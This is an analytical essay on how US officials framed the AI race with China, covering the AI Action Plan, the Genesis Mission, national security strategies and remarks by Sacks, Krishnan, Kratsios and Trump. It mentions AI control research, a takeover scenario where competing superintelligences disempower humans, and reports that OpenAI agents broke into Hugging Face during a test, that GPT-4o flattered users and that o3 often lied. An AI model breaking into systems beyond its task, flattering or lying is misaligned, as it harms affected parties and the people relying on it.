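- **Diplomacy and security.** Sell American AI to allies, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and test the most powerful models for dangers to national security.

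The third pillar contains most of the reasoning behind the claim about ecosystems. American companies would sell allies the whole technology stack, from chips to applications. The allies would build on it, which would spread American standards and make them part of "an enduring global alliance". If America did not meet their demand, those countries would buy from its rivals and come to depend on them, which the three officials called an "unforced error".

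This argument is about size, which is different from being first to AGI. A country could have the most customers with the second-best models, or build AGI first in a laboratory that sells nothing. If being first to AGI is decisive, a large customer base would matter only if it helped a country get there sooner. The argument also explains the economic benefits much better than the military ones. The officials cared about capability too. They wrote at the start of the first pillar that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but immediately added that it must also lead in applying them.

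Trump's AI Action Plan predicted that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, with new drugs, new materials and the deciphering of ancient scrolls. It also promised, as Vance had in Paris, that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it, which is an odd promise if you expect AGI. The White House may not have been sure the promise would hold, since the plan asked the Labor Department to prepare for a range of possible effects on jobs and to retrain people who lose theirs.

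The most aggressive sentence in the AI Action Plan is a quotation from Trump, placed before the introduction. He called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", because breakthroughs could reshape the global balance of power. This comes closer than anything his advisers wrote to saying that a lead in AI would be decisive. But he was referring to several technologies, with AI as his example, and he was describing what he wanted for America. He did not say what would happen to America if China achieved that dominance instead.

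### Five mentions of China

The plan does not use the words "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Its main text uses "China" twice and "Chinese" three times, never in reference to China building a more capable model than America's. Two of the five mentions are in an instruction to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. One is about China's electricity grid, and two are about Chinese influence on international bodies, where Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

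Elsewhere the officials wrote of "adversaries", "rivals" and "countries of concern", terms generally understood to mean China. Axios (2025) reported that the plan focused on beating China, and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described its aim as supremacy in the race with China. Both were right that China was the rival. However, the plan doesn't describe what China would do with better AI, though someone who had read only the coverage might expect it to.

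The officials conceded that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built up its grid, and that other countries, "including our adversaries", had raced ahead of America in collecting scientific data. They proposed to catch up in both areas. So they evidently thought that a country could fall behind in something important to AI and recover, although a lead in electricity or data is not the kind of lead that the decisive reading is about.

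### What happened to the loser of the space race

The introduction compares the AI race with the space race, which America won, and the officials thought it imperative to win this one too. Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance* connected the comparison with the Moon landing, whose 56th anniversary fell that month. The comparison is worth taking literally because the space race is the plan's only example of a technological race that ended with a winner.

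The Soviet Union led in space at first. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in 1961, with the United States second both times, but the United States then overtook it and landed people on the Moon in 1969. The Soviet Union never did, and all four launches of its giant Moon rocket failed. It had lost prestige and a lot of money, but it kept its independence, its nuclear weapons and its space programme. It launched the first space station in 1971, and in 1975 a Soviet spacecraft docked with an American one in orbit. The Soviet state collapsed in 1991, for reasons that had little to do with the Moon. Between 2011 and 2020, NASA had no spacecraft that could carry people, so it bought seats on Russian ones.

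If the AI race is like the space race, coming second is embarrassing and expensive, but the loser can recover. The winner also has to work to keep its lead. In August 2026, the White House still listed "clear technological superiority" in space as something the armed forces needed to maintain.

A good objection to this is that rockets don't design better rockets. Winning the race to the Moon gave the winner little help in the next race, whereas a country whose AI speeds up AI research might gain such help. There was also a more dangerous competition behind the space race, over nuclear missiles. The rocket that launched the first satellite was built as one, and a country left without them might have been in real trouble, though in the end both sides had plenty.

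The space race comparison is only weak evidence of what the three officials believed. They probably weren't thinking about the Soviet Union's fate. Americans remember the space race fondly, so someone who privately believed the AI race would be decisive could have used the comparison just as easily. But someone who wanted to warn readers that the loser would be finished would not have chosen this example.

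### The graver passages

The AI Action Plan also warns that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these dangers in partnership with the companies that make them.

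The Action Plan's reason was that, because America was ahead, the risks in its models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This assumes that adversaries will soon have what America has now. That could be true of today's models and false of AGI, but the wording suggests that America would have to keep renewing its lead.

The Action Plan also called for CAISI and the national security agencies to test foreign systems for hidden backdoors, track how widely other countries used them and compare their capabilities with those of American systems. The intelligence agencies were to give priority to collecting information on "foreign frontier AI projects". The public part of Biden's national security memorandum contained no such instruction. Officials would want this information if they feared that China might secretly reach AGI first, but also if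 they were worried only about better Chinese hacking.

The AI Action Plan acknowledges that even the people who build frontier systems often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, covering interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), robustness and "AI control". Researchers generally use that last term for methods of keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is working against its makers. But the plan's stated reason for the programme is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Somebody worried about losing control of AI would fund the same research, so the reason may not matter very much.

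One of the plan's few new obligations concerns biosecurity. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on institutions to report that they comply. The officials were worried about malicious individuals, and a Chinese lead would make little difference to that danger.

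The passages on chips are the clearest support for the security-loss reading. The officials wrote that advanced computing power enables "novel military capabilities", and that denying it to adversaries was therefore a matter of national security. They recommended:

- using features on the chips themselves to check which country they are in;
- having intelligence officers help the Commerce Department find diverted chips;
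- extending controls from chipmaking machines to the components inside them;
- pressing allies to adopt the same controls, if necessary with tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict foreign goods made with American technology.

The AI Action Plan called for the Pentagon to secure priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. It also called for data centres for intelligence work that could withstand attack by the most capable states, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI might have later. The plan came closest to discussing AGI in a short passage on basic research, which predicted that new breakthroughs might transform AI as language models had, and called it imperative that America remain the leading pioneer. It recommended giving such research priority in a forthcoming research plan.

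### The drafters and the critics

Dean Ball was the plan's "organizing author", according to the interview series Statecraft. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 and announced on 11 August that he was leaving to rejoin the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as MeriTalk reported.

That think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had published its own recommendations for the plan, which give some idea of the thinking in Ball's circle. It gave three reasons why the plan was urgent: competition with China, barriers that keep businesses from adopting AI, and the "sui generis nature of AGI". It warned of risks unlike any others, said that experts disagreed widely about how near and how severe they were, and recommended policies that would work in many possible futures.

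America's AI Action Plan openly adopts the first two reasons. It even argues that the main obstacle to using AI is now slow adoption by large organizations rather than the technology. It does not name the third reason, AGI, though its testing, interpretability research and biosecurity rules are what one might recommend with AGI in mind. Somebody may have cut the word during clearance, or the officials who signed the plan may never have wanted it. The think tank's paper shows that people close to the drafting took AGI seriously, but not that AGI shaped the plan.

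Insurance Journal (2025) published a complaint that the plan ignored AGI and superintelligence, which would make AI systems' decisions even harder to understand. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were generally pleasantly surprised. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the proposals far better than the rhetoric around them. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* was also positive, but warned that nobody knew how much money would go to interpretability and that the promise might be lip service.

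### What they would pay to win

Rubio took the hardest line against coming second. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, he called winning the race "non-negotiable". But his reasons were that America had to stay dominant to promote prosperity and protect its economic and national security, and he wanted the world to keep running on American technology. He and his co-authors warned of losing customers and influence over standards, of allies depending on China, and of adversaries having better weapons. They never said whether America could recover from these losses, most of which are reversible.

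Trump's advisers were willing to make moderate sacrifices to stay ahead. To build faster, they would give up environmental reviews and what they called "radical climate dogma", whereas Biden and Sullivan wanted the new electricity to be clean. They would also consider withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws, and would risk quarrels with allies over chips. But they disliked climate policy and regulation anyway, so their willingness to give these up is weak evidence of how much they feared losing to China.

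The Action Plan did not propose taking over the leading laboratories or making companies submit models for testing. It encouraged open models, which developers release for "anyone in the world to download and modify", but left each company to decide what to release. It argued that such models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". This policy makes sense if the race is mainly economic, but it would be reckless if the country with the best model were about to win permanently, because China could download that model too. The same month, the administration reversed its controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip, and Ben Buchanan complained in a statement quoted by Transformer that the sales threatened American dominance in AI.

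On this evidence, the plan mainly fits the economic reading, but its passages on chips and dangerous models fit the security-loss reading. Nothing in the plan supports the existential reading in either sense.

### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the programme that built the atomic bomb. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme.

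Trump wrote that the Manhattan Project had been instrumental in winning the Second World War, and that America was now in a race for global technology dominance. He did not name a competitor or explain what would happen if America lost, though this comparison, unlike the one with space, suggests that coming second could be a catastrophe. The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and a German bomb in 1944 might well have decided the war.

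The project he ordered is mostly about science. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, was to combine their supercomputers and the government's huge datasets on one platform. Scientists would use it to train AI models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

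Trump's order has little in common with the secretive emergency programme that Sullivan and Feldman later had in mind when they wrote of a new Manhattan Project. He made it subject to the money Congress had already provided, invited companies and universities to take part, and told his science adviser to look for ways to work with scientists abroad. The order has rules on classification and cybersecurity, as one would expect at nuclear laboratories, but its purpose is to get more people using the platform.

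Its list of fields includes semiconductors, which could matter for AGI because AI that designs better chips would help to build better AI, a slow form of recursive self-improvement. Trump also promised a "dramatic acceleration in AI development". But he presented the benefits as faster discovery, "energy dominance", more productive workers and stronger national security, and did not suggest that the process would leave America's rivals unable to catch up.

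### The National Security Strategy

Trump issued his second National Security Strategy in December 2025, though its cover is dated November, according to Nelson, Pierini and colleagues (2026). These Carnegie Endowment scholars called it a stunning departure from earlier strategies. AI has a small but prominent part in it. In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), one of the country's five core interests abroad is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward".

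The chapter on Asia gives the administration's view of China in more detail, and its main part is headed "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes". There the White House complained of subsidies, stolen intellectual property and threats to supplies of rare minerals, and said it wanted more balanced trade. It predicted that with steady growth the American economy would go from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s, which is about 3% a year if it takes ten years. People who expected AGI to transform the economy would surely have predicted more, though the White House may simply have taken an official forecast without thinking about AI.

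One sentence in that chapter makes a much stronger claim, placing AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that "will decide the future of military power". Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House wrote that the United States cannot let any nation become so dominant that it could threaten American interests. The strategy does not connect the two passages, though together they could support the view that a lead in AI would be decisive, since a country that won in AI might become dominant in this way. It lists AI alongside undersea warfare, space and nuclear weapons, and its remedy is to invest in research. The paragraph about dominant nations also rejects global domination as a goal for America itself, which is in tension with the "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance that Trump had demanded in July.

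In the strategy, the White House put the country's survival as an independent republic first among its aims. It used its strongest language for immigration, describing control of the border as "fundamental to the survival of the United States as a sovereign republic", and wrote nothing like that about AI. Biden had also reserved his strongest word for another issue, the climate.

### AGI in the strategy of August 2026

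The White House finally used the term AGI in August 2026, in the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which the law requires after each National Security Strategy. The document lists AI among technologies that could transform security, because "approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence" could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It also lists biotechnology and quantum technology, with warnings that are about as serious.

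The strategy does not say what the threats are, who might pose them or when. It acknowledges significant uncertainty about the timing and consequences of some fast-moving technologies, but says this cannot mean halting progress. It treats the uncertainty as a reason to lead, since a leading country is less likely to be surprised by another's breakthrough. This is a modest argument for being first, more as a precaution than as a way to win a war. The strategy's battlefield targets are "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI.

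They also gave a reason to doubt that any one invention could defeat the United States. America can deliver nuclear weapons by submarine, land-based missile and bomber, and an enemy would have to solve a different hard problem to stop each. "No single breakthrough defeats all three," they wrote. They wanted the same redundancy in other vital systems, so that a successful attack would weaken them without making them fail all at once. This applies the security-loss reading to engineering, because it assumes that attacks will do damage and calls for systems that can recover.

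AGI is the technology most likely to break that rule. An AI that could do most intellectual work would not be a single breakthrough in the sense they meant, because a country could have it work on finding submarines, penetrating command networks and improving air defences at the same time. They did not discuss whether it would succeed at all of these before the other side caught up. They did leave room for agreements with rivals, and suggested that "mutual restraint" can sometimes serve American interests, as it has with biological weapons and with weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They did not say whether AI might be such a case.

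## White House advisers Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios: the race as a contest for market share

David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios had the job of explaining what the Trump administration meant by winning the AI race. They mostly meant that the world should use American chips and models. Sacks and Krishnan both said publicly that talk of AGI was overblown, which is consistent with that goal. It would be a strange goal for people who expected the first country with AGI to win everything. Sacks also gave his reasons, which can be checked against later events.

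### Sacks on why nobody would run away with the lead

Sacks was Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto when he posted his argument on X on Saturday, 9 August 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, to some disappointment. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took its title from his word for the state of the industry, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, a post on an economics blog, reproduces his text in full. He reasoned as follows:

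1. Forecasts of doom assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others in the dust and soon become a godlike superintelligence.
2. In fact, the leading models were clustering around similar scores on benchmarks.
3. Companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".
4. Models were specialising in such things as coding, mathematics or personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.
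5. The doom forecasts were therefore wrong, and AI capability was more decentralised than many people had predicted.

He thought this was close to the best case for America. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought would help the country win the race and prevent any one entity from controlling AI. He expected a large role for open models, which he said offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He mentioned China only when discussing these models, saying it had "gone all-in on open source" and that he wanted more American companies to compete with it.

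Sacks included two caveats. He wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and near the end he said the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom was over. Both caveats allow for consolidation among companies, but he didn't discuss the possibility that a takeoff was still to come.

He also never denied that a fast takeoff would be decisive. His argument depends on the idea that a self-improving leader would leave everybody else behind, and he denied only that this was happening. Someone who reasons this way ought to become much more worried about a Chinese lead if evidence of a takeoff appears.

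If he was right, second place should be tolerable. Five American companies couldn't pull far ahead of one another, so China presumably couldn't pull far ahead of America either. The comparison is a bit shaky, though, because American laboratories hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, and Washington was trying to stop China from doing either.

Sacks most feared a domestic threat, "a marriage of corporate and state power" in which safety teams became a tool of government censorship. He thought this was the most likely dystopia. He said Orwellian outcomes were more likely in a winner-take-all market than in one where several strong companies competed.

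### What clustering can and can't show

The argument is weak where it infers from the clustering of models that the forecasts have failed. Clustering shows that no takeoff has happened yet, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one is coming.

The clustering and overtaking that Sacks saw in August 2025 are consistent with either no takeoff or a takeoff a few years away. In the explosive case of Ord's equation for AI growth, a constant six-month head start eventually becomes an enormous gap in capability, but five years before the formula reaches infinity, the leader is still only 1.2 times as capable as the follower. Benchmark scores at that stage would be clustered, and a lucky training run or an early release could easily put the follower ahead for a while.

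Specialisation is better evidence for his view. If training a model in mathematics no longer makes it much better at other things, it is harder to see how one system would pull ahead at everything. But one of the specialisms he listed is coding, which matters most for building the next AI.

Marginal Revolution agreed with Sacks that GPT-5 was good and that it didn't support the more extreme predictions, whether utopian or destructive. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* disagreed with him about the pace of progress. It argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for a bigger model, and that capabilities were still advancing fast by the measurements of METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. I don't think these two positions conflict, since companies can all advance quickly without any of them getting far ahead.

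Events in 2026 seem to give some support to Sacks's description of clustering, overtaking and specialising. The leading American companies were still releasing frontier models within days of one another that November, and the top company depended on the test, with OpenAI ahead on professional tasks and Google ahead on Arena.

Sacks had treated AI self-improvement as a discredited prediction. The evidence hardest to reconcile with that view comes from Anthropic. By its count, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development a year later, in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic was, however, measuring its own product.

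However, AI could do a share of the research without setting off an intelligence explosion. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast. The evidence that Chan and colleagues review also doesn't settle whether each gain makes the next one easier. The evidence of 2026 therefore weakens the case for Sacks's confidence that the forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't show that they were right.

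Sacks had changed his description of the industry by then. In a post of 13 September 2026, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by any reasonable metric. He had counted five companies thirteen months earlier. He noted the two companies' claim that recursive self-improvement was widening their lead, but neither accepted nor disputed it, saying only that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories.

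This is roughly the change he had allowed for in 2025, but he didn't say whether it altered his conclusion. The word "duopoly" also suited his aim of making two companies responsible for their own decisions. Google's first place on Arena two months later suggests he exaggerated.

### Would a balance of power be safe?

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had liked the AI Action Plan better than its rhetoric, raises a different objection to the argument. He thinks humans could still lose even if no model gets far ahead of the others. According to the summary of his view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a 95% chance of making AI systems that do what people mean would still leave at least a 5% risk of doom. The risk could be much higher, because obedient superintelligences competing for resources would still outcompete humans and leave them powerless.

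If he is right, some forecasts of doom don't depend on a fast takeoff or a single winner, so Sacks's opening premise is false. Clustering would protect America from a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, but everyone would still be exposed to the dangers of superintelligence itself.

Sacks's post contains two possible replies. In the first, he quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. This mostly restates the point in dispute, because Mowshowitz doubts that the humans would keep any power. The better reply is Sacks's observation that AI models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". People had to choose the goal, supply the context, check the output and repeat these steps. As long as that remains true, competition between AI systems is competition between the people who use them.

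It was still largely true of ordinary businesses in mid-2026. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* cites a survey by the outlet's research arm in which 85% of construction companies, 90% of retailers and every wholesale firm limited AI agents to looking things up, and none let them act with full autonomy. But Anthropic's figures show people supervising less closely at a company that builds AI, and competition could push other firms to do the same, because checking everything slows a firm down. Sacks's reply describes how people used AI in 2025, whereas Mowshowitz is worried about what people will do when the systems are much better than they are.

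### "Effectively proven wrong"

Krishnan, who worked under Sacks, went further, writing on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Secondary accounts disagree about the date, but he must have posted it by the end of August 2025, because Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable*, a weekly issue published just before Labor Day (1 September), quotes it.

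In the same issue, Dean Ball, who had just left the White House after organising the drafting of the AI Action Plan, said there was a lot of scepticism inside the administration about recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He thought most officials considered the idea "overblown and unlikely to happen". Transformer took Krishnan's post as confirmation.

Ball's account is probably the best evidence of what Trump's officials believed in mid-2025. He had worked with them, he no longer needed clearance, and he was describing a general attitude rather than relying on one phrase. His account also helps explain why the Action Plan doesn't mention AGI. The drafters may not have been hiding a belief in a decisive race, since most of their colleagues apparently didn't hold one.

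Krishnan's remark is hard to judge as a forecast because he didn't define "imminent". If he meant within a year, he has a good case, since GPT-6's failures at debugging suggest that AGI still hadn't arrived in late 2026. If he meant within five or ten years, nothing in August 2025 could have proved that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time. A disappointing product is some evidence of slower progress, but it doesn't rule out a better product in 2028.

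The longer period is the one that matters for policy towards China, since chip factories and alliances take years to build. A reader made this point well in a comment on Mowshowitz's *AI 130 Talking Past the Sale*, defending chip sales to China, which Mowshowitz had called crazy. The reader argued that the computing power China could buy in 2024 or 2025 won't matter in 2035, but the strength of its own chip industry will, and that strict controls encourage China to build one. The argument fails if the critical year is 2027. The reader thought 2035 was a reasonable guess, and on that guess Krishnan's policy makes sense even if AGI does arrive.

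### How to count a market share

Krishnan wanted the US to compete for market share instead of racing to AGI. In August 2025, he criticized "classic deep state Washington thinking" about technology, writing that people who thought this way cared only about control and risk and didn't understand how developers choose what to build on. For the American stack to win, he wrote, the country had to "maximize marketshare". He repeated this at two conferences in Washington that September.

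He told Axios that "the metric is market share" and suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In principle, one could add up all the tokens that the world's AI systems process and work out what share runs on American technology. Axios called the idea aspirational, since it is especially hard to find out how much people use Chinese systems.

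Market share is also hard to define. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data centre, the chips and the data centre count for America and the model counts for China. Krishnan wanted to win at every layer, so he would need to measure at least the shares of chips, data centres and models separately. These could move in opposite directions, with China gaining a large share of models while America kept most of the chip market.

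CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* takes the same idea further. It argues that the great power that generates tokens most effectively will sit at the "commanding heights" of a new international system, and that the main strategic question of the century is who builds the token supply chain. On this view, token output measures national power as well as sales. That is reasonable if AI is like electricity, where what matters is how much a country can produce and use.

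Market share is a bad measure of who is closer to AI that would give a decisive advantage. A laboratory that used AI to build much better AI might process fewer tokens than a popular homework app, and it would have no customers for that work. China could reach superintelligence even as it fell behind in market share. An official who adopts market share as *the* metric either thinks this very unlikely or hasn't considered it. Krishnan's post about imminent AGI suggests that he thinks it very unlikely.

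Some of his language was much stronger than his metric. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that he told a Politico conference on 16 September 2025 that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for America if it built enough. He was talking about data centres, chips and getting other countries to use American models, so he probably meant that customers who had built on one stack would find it hard to leave, rather than that the loser could never recover.

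Customers do get locked in, particularly by chips and data centres, which are expensive to replace. Models are easier to swap, and dominant technology companies have been displaced before. Axios pointed out in its report on Sacks's post that Google took over a search industry that had seemed well established. If a newcomer can do that, a lead held by either America or China could be overcome.

Krishnan, who measured the race in market share, also spoke of "an existential race with China". The phrase is weak evidence of his views without the conversation around it. He can hardly have meant the survival of humanity, because he thought that worry had misled Biden's officials. He may have meant national independence, if he feared that a country running on Chinese AI would end up taking orders from Beijing. Sullivan and Vance both described something similar. But that kind of dependence grows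 gradually, as market share does, so "existential" would overstate what a country loses if its share falls to, say, 40%.

He seems most likely to have meant "extremely important", which is how many people in business use the word. In the Politico talk he gave the race with China as one reason why California shouldn't set the rules for AI, and it would be odd to claim in an argument over state legislation that the country's survival was at stake. The losses he described were customers, influence and some security, and he never said that America couldn't win them back.

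### Kratsios and "adoption"

Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defined winning the same way in May 2026. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he said people often asked him what the administration meant by winning the AI race, and he always answered "adoption, adoption, adoption". He wanted government, industry and consumers to use American AI, and developing countries to be "reliant on the American tech stack".

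Julia Boorstin of CNBC asked Kratsios about China's order that Meta unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI company. He said it showed that the Chinese knew America was the "undisputed leader" and would do everything they could to catch up, "just like any competitor". The order could just as well show that Beijing wanted to keep a good company out of American hands. By comparing China to any competitor, Kratsios treated its efforts to catch up as normal, and he didn't say what would happen if they succeeded.

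Kratsios came closer to the security-loss reading when he discussed Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. He called this an opportunity, saying America had "a moment in time" to use the model to find and repair holes in its own systems before adversaries exploited them. This assumes that the advantage will be brief, and that a few months' lead is worth having because the defender can use it to build something lasting, in this case what he called the strongest cyber fortress in the world.

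He expected later models to raise similar problems with biological and nuclear threats, and he wanted the government to be able to test for them. He did not mention AGI. When Boorstin asked about layoffs, he said he wasn't a labour economist, and that Americans had created new industries after earlier upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution. That precedent would not be very reassuring if machines came to do nearly all intellectual work.

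In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control. He also dislikes general AI laws at home. He told Boorstin that a single law for AI "kind of falls apart", as he thought Europe's had, and that existing agencies should regulate particular uses. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would handle an AI medical test. But he did want one national framework to replace a patchwork of state laws, mainly because start-ups can't afford lawyers in 50 states.

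His rejection of global governance is consistent with either reading, because a person who thought the first country to AGI would rule the world and a person who wanted to sell more software would both refuse to be bound by the UN.

### Two departures

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. He had served the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, though not consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside volunteers. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all of its first 13 members were current or former chief executives of big technology companies.

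The move is weak evidence of a change in policy. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported that Trump had already said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the council. But the move does mean that Sacks's statements since March 2026 are advice from a well-connected outsider.

Krishnan followed at the end of June. According to The Jerusalem Post, he gave no reason but said he wanted to help with some of the large challenges AI posed for America. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that an aide named Baasch, who had worked with both men on overriding state AI laws, was continuing their work.

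In an exit interview with the *Financial Times* on 3 July, which PYMNTS summarises, Krishnan promised that "There will not be an FDA for AI". He said an agency that made companies hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". Weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had delayed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These actions don't strictly contradict Krishnan, who was ruling out a permanent licensing agency. But officials who stop a model's release are treating it as more dangerous than a product competing for market share, and his view evidently didn't decide those cases.

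A few weeks after leaving, he said on the *Inside White House AI Policy* episode of the podcast Law, disrupted that Biden's team had "purely focused on existential risks" and had made it hard for allies to get American technology. He called this "absolutely the wrong way to handle this AI race with China". His complaint about allies has some basis, since Biden's last export rules did limit sales to many friendly countries. But he greatly exaggerated the focus on existential risks. Biden and Harris talked far more about fraud, bias, jobs and weapons than about human extinction, and their national security memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI faster.

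### "Go ahead"

The clearest test of what Sacks would risk to stay ahead of China came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In a post on 13 September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, but they should stop pretending that they needed permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a new approval process. He said they would earn goodwill by slowing down, but if they didn't, he would conclude that they had only wanted rules that suited them or had been running an "election-season psyop".

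He argued that the two companies had selfish reasons to slow down anyway. They could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers already punished companies whose models behaved unpredictably. He cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

Mowshowitz doubts that the market punishes misalignment. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he says OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users so much that some still demand it back, and that people kept using the company's o3 model, which often lied, because it was the best at reasoning. He does accept that customers want reliability, which is the stronger part of Sacks's case. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made a similar point that weekend.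 Wang said that people need agents they can trust to do what they ask, and that alignment could become the limit on how fast Meta scales up. But buyers can't easily tell whether a model that does what it is told today would still do so if it were far more capable.

Sacks mentioned China in only one sentence, near the end, where he wrote that it was very unlikely to join a global agreement and that this "has to be taken into account as well". He didn't say how. In May 2025, Vance had worried that Americans might end up enslaved if America paused and China didn't. Sacks considered two companies to be the whole American frontier, and he told them they were free to slow down even though he expected China to carry on.

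If a few months might settle who dominates the world, as the decisive reading holds, the government would have to stop the leading American laboratories from slowing down, or at least beg them not to. Nobody who believed that could make Sacks's offer lightly. Perhaps he didn't expect the laboratories to accept it. Townhall thought he was calling a bluff, which would carry no risk if they backed down. But they might have accepted, and he said that a slower pace would create "breathing room" for a better debate about regulation. He seems to have thought that America could slow down without serious harm.

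## President Trump on AI and "super intelligence", 2024 to 2026

Sacks told the leading American companies to go ahead and slow down if they were frightened, but Trump opposed slowing down. In September 2026 he told reporters, the United Nations and an audience at the White House that whoever wins AI wins, and that nobody can come second. Taken literally, this means a lead in AI would be decisive. But Trump talks about winning whatever the subject, and he has never explained what the winner would get.

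### From "alarming" to "genius"

In February 2024, before he returned to office, Trump told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because there was no real solution to it. He was thinking largely of fake videos, including one that showed him endorsing a product.

On 13 June 2024, Trump called AI a "superpower" that a country would want to have from the beginning, speaking on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the YouTuber and wrestler Logan Paul. But he agreed with Paul that it was alarming. He mentioned people who say AI will take over the human race, and seemed content to wait and see whether they were right. He also spoke of a "super-duper AI" to come. He then said somebody had used AI to write him a beautiful speech in about 15 seconds, and joked about firing his speechwriter.

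In the same conversation, Trump called China the main threat in AI and said America had to take the lead. He turned almost immediately to electricity, which he thought the industry would need in enormous amounts. So he had heard of both dangers that people call existential, AI taking over and a rival getting ahead. He wanted America to lead because AI was going to happen anyway, and he didn't describe what China would do if it led.

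On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That evening, Trump told House Republicans in Florida that the model should be a "wake-up call" for American industries, which had to concentrate on competing to win. He also called it a positive development, because a cheaper method would save American companies money too.

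Trump treated the news as a business owner might treat a competitor's clever new product. Someone who thought the first country to build AGI would win permanently should have found that day frightening. Trump had a reason to sound calm while markets were falling, but he could have done that without welcoming the news.

Trump went further on 23 July 2025, when he launched the AI Action Plan at a Washington event co-hosted by the podcast that Sacks helps to present. He said it would be American policy to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, which he compared to a beautiful baby that the country had to let grow. He also said that American children would not live on a planet controlled by the algorithms of the country's adversaries, which is the most specific thing he has said about losing. That remark describes a loss of freedom, which comes close to the existential reading in its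 national sense. But it was a single line in a long speech, and he spent much more time on power stations, copyright and red tape.

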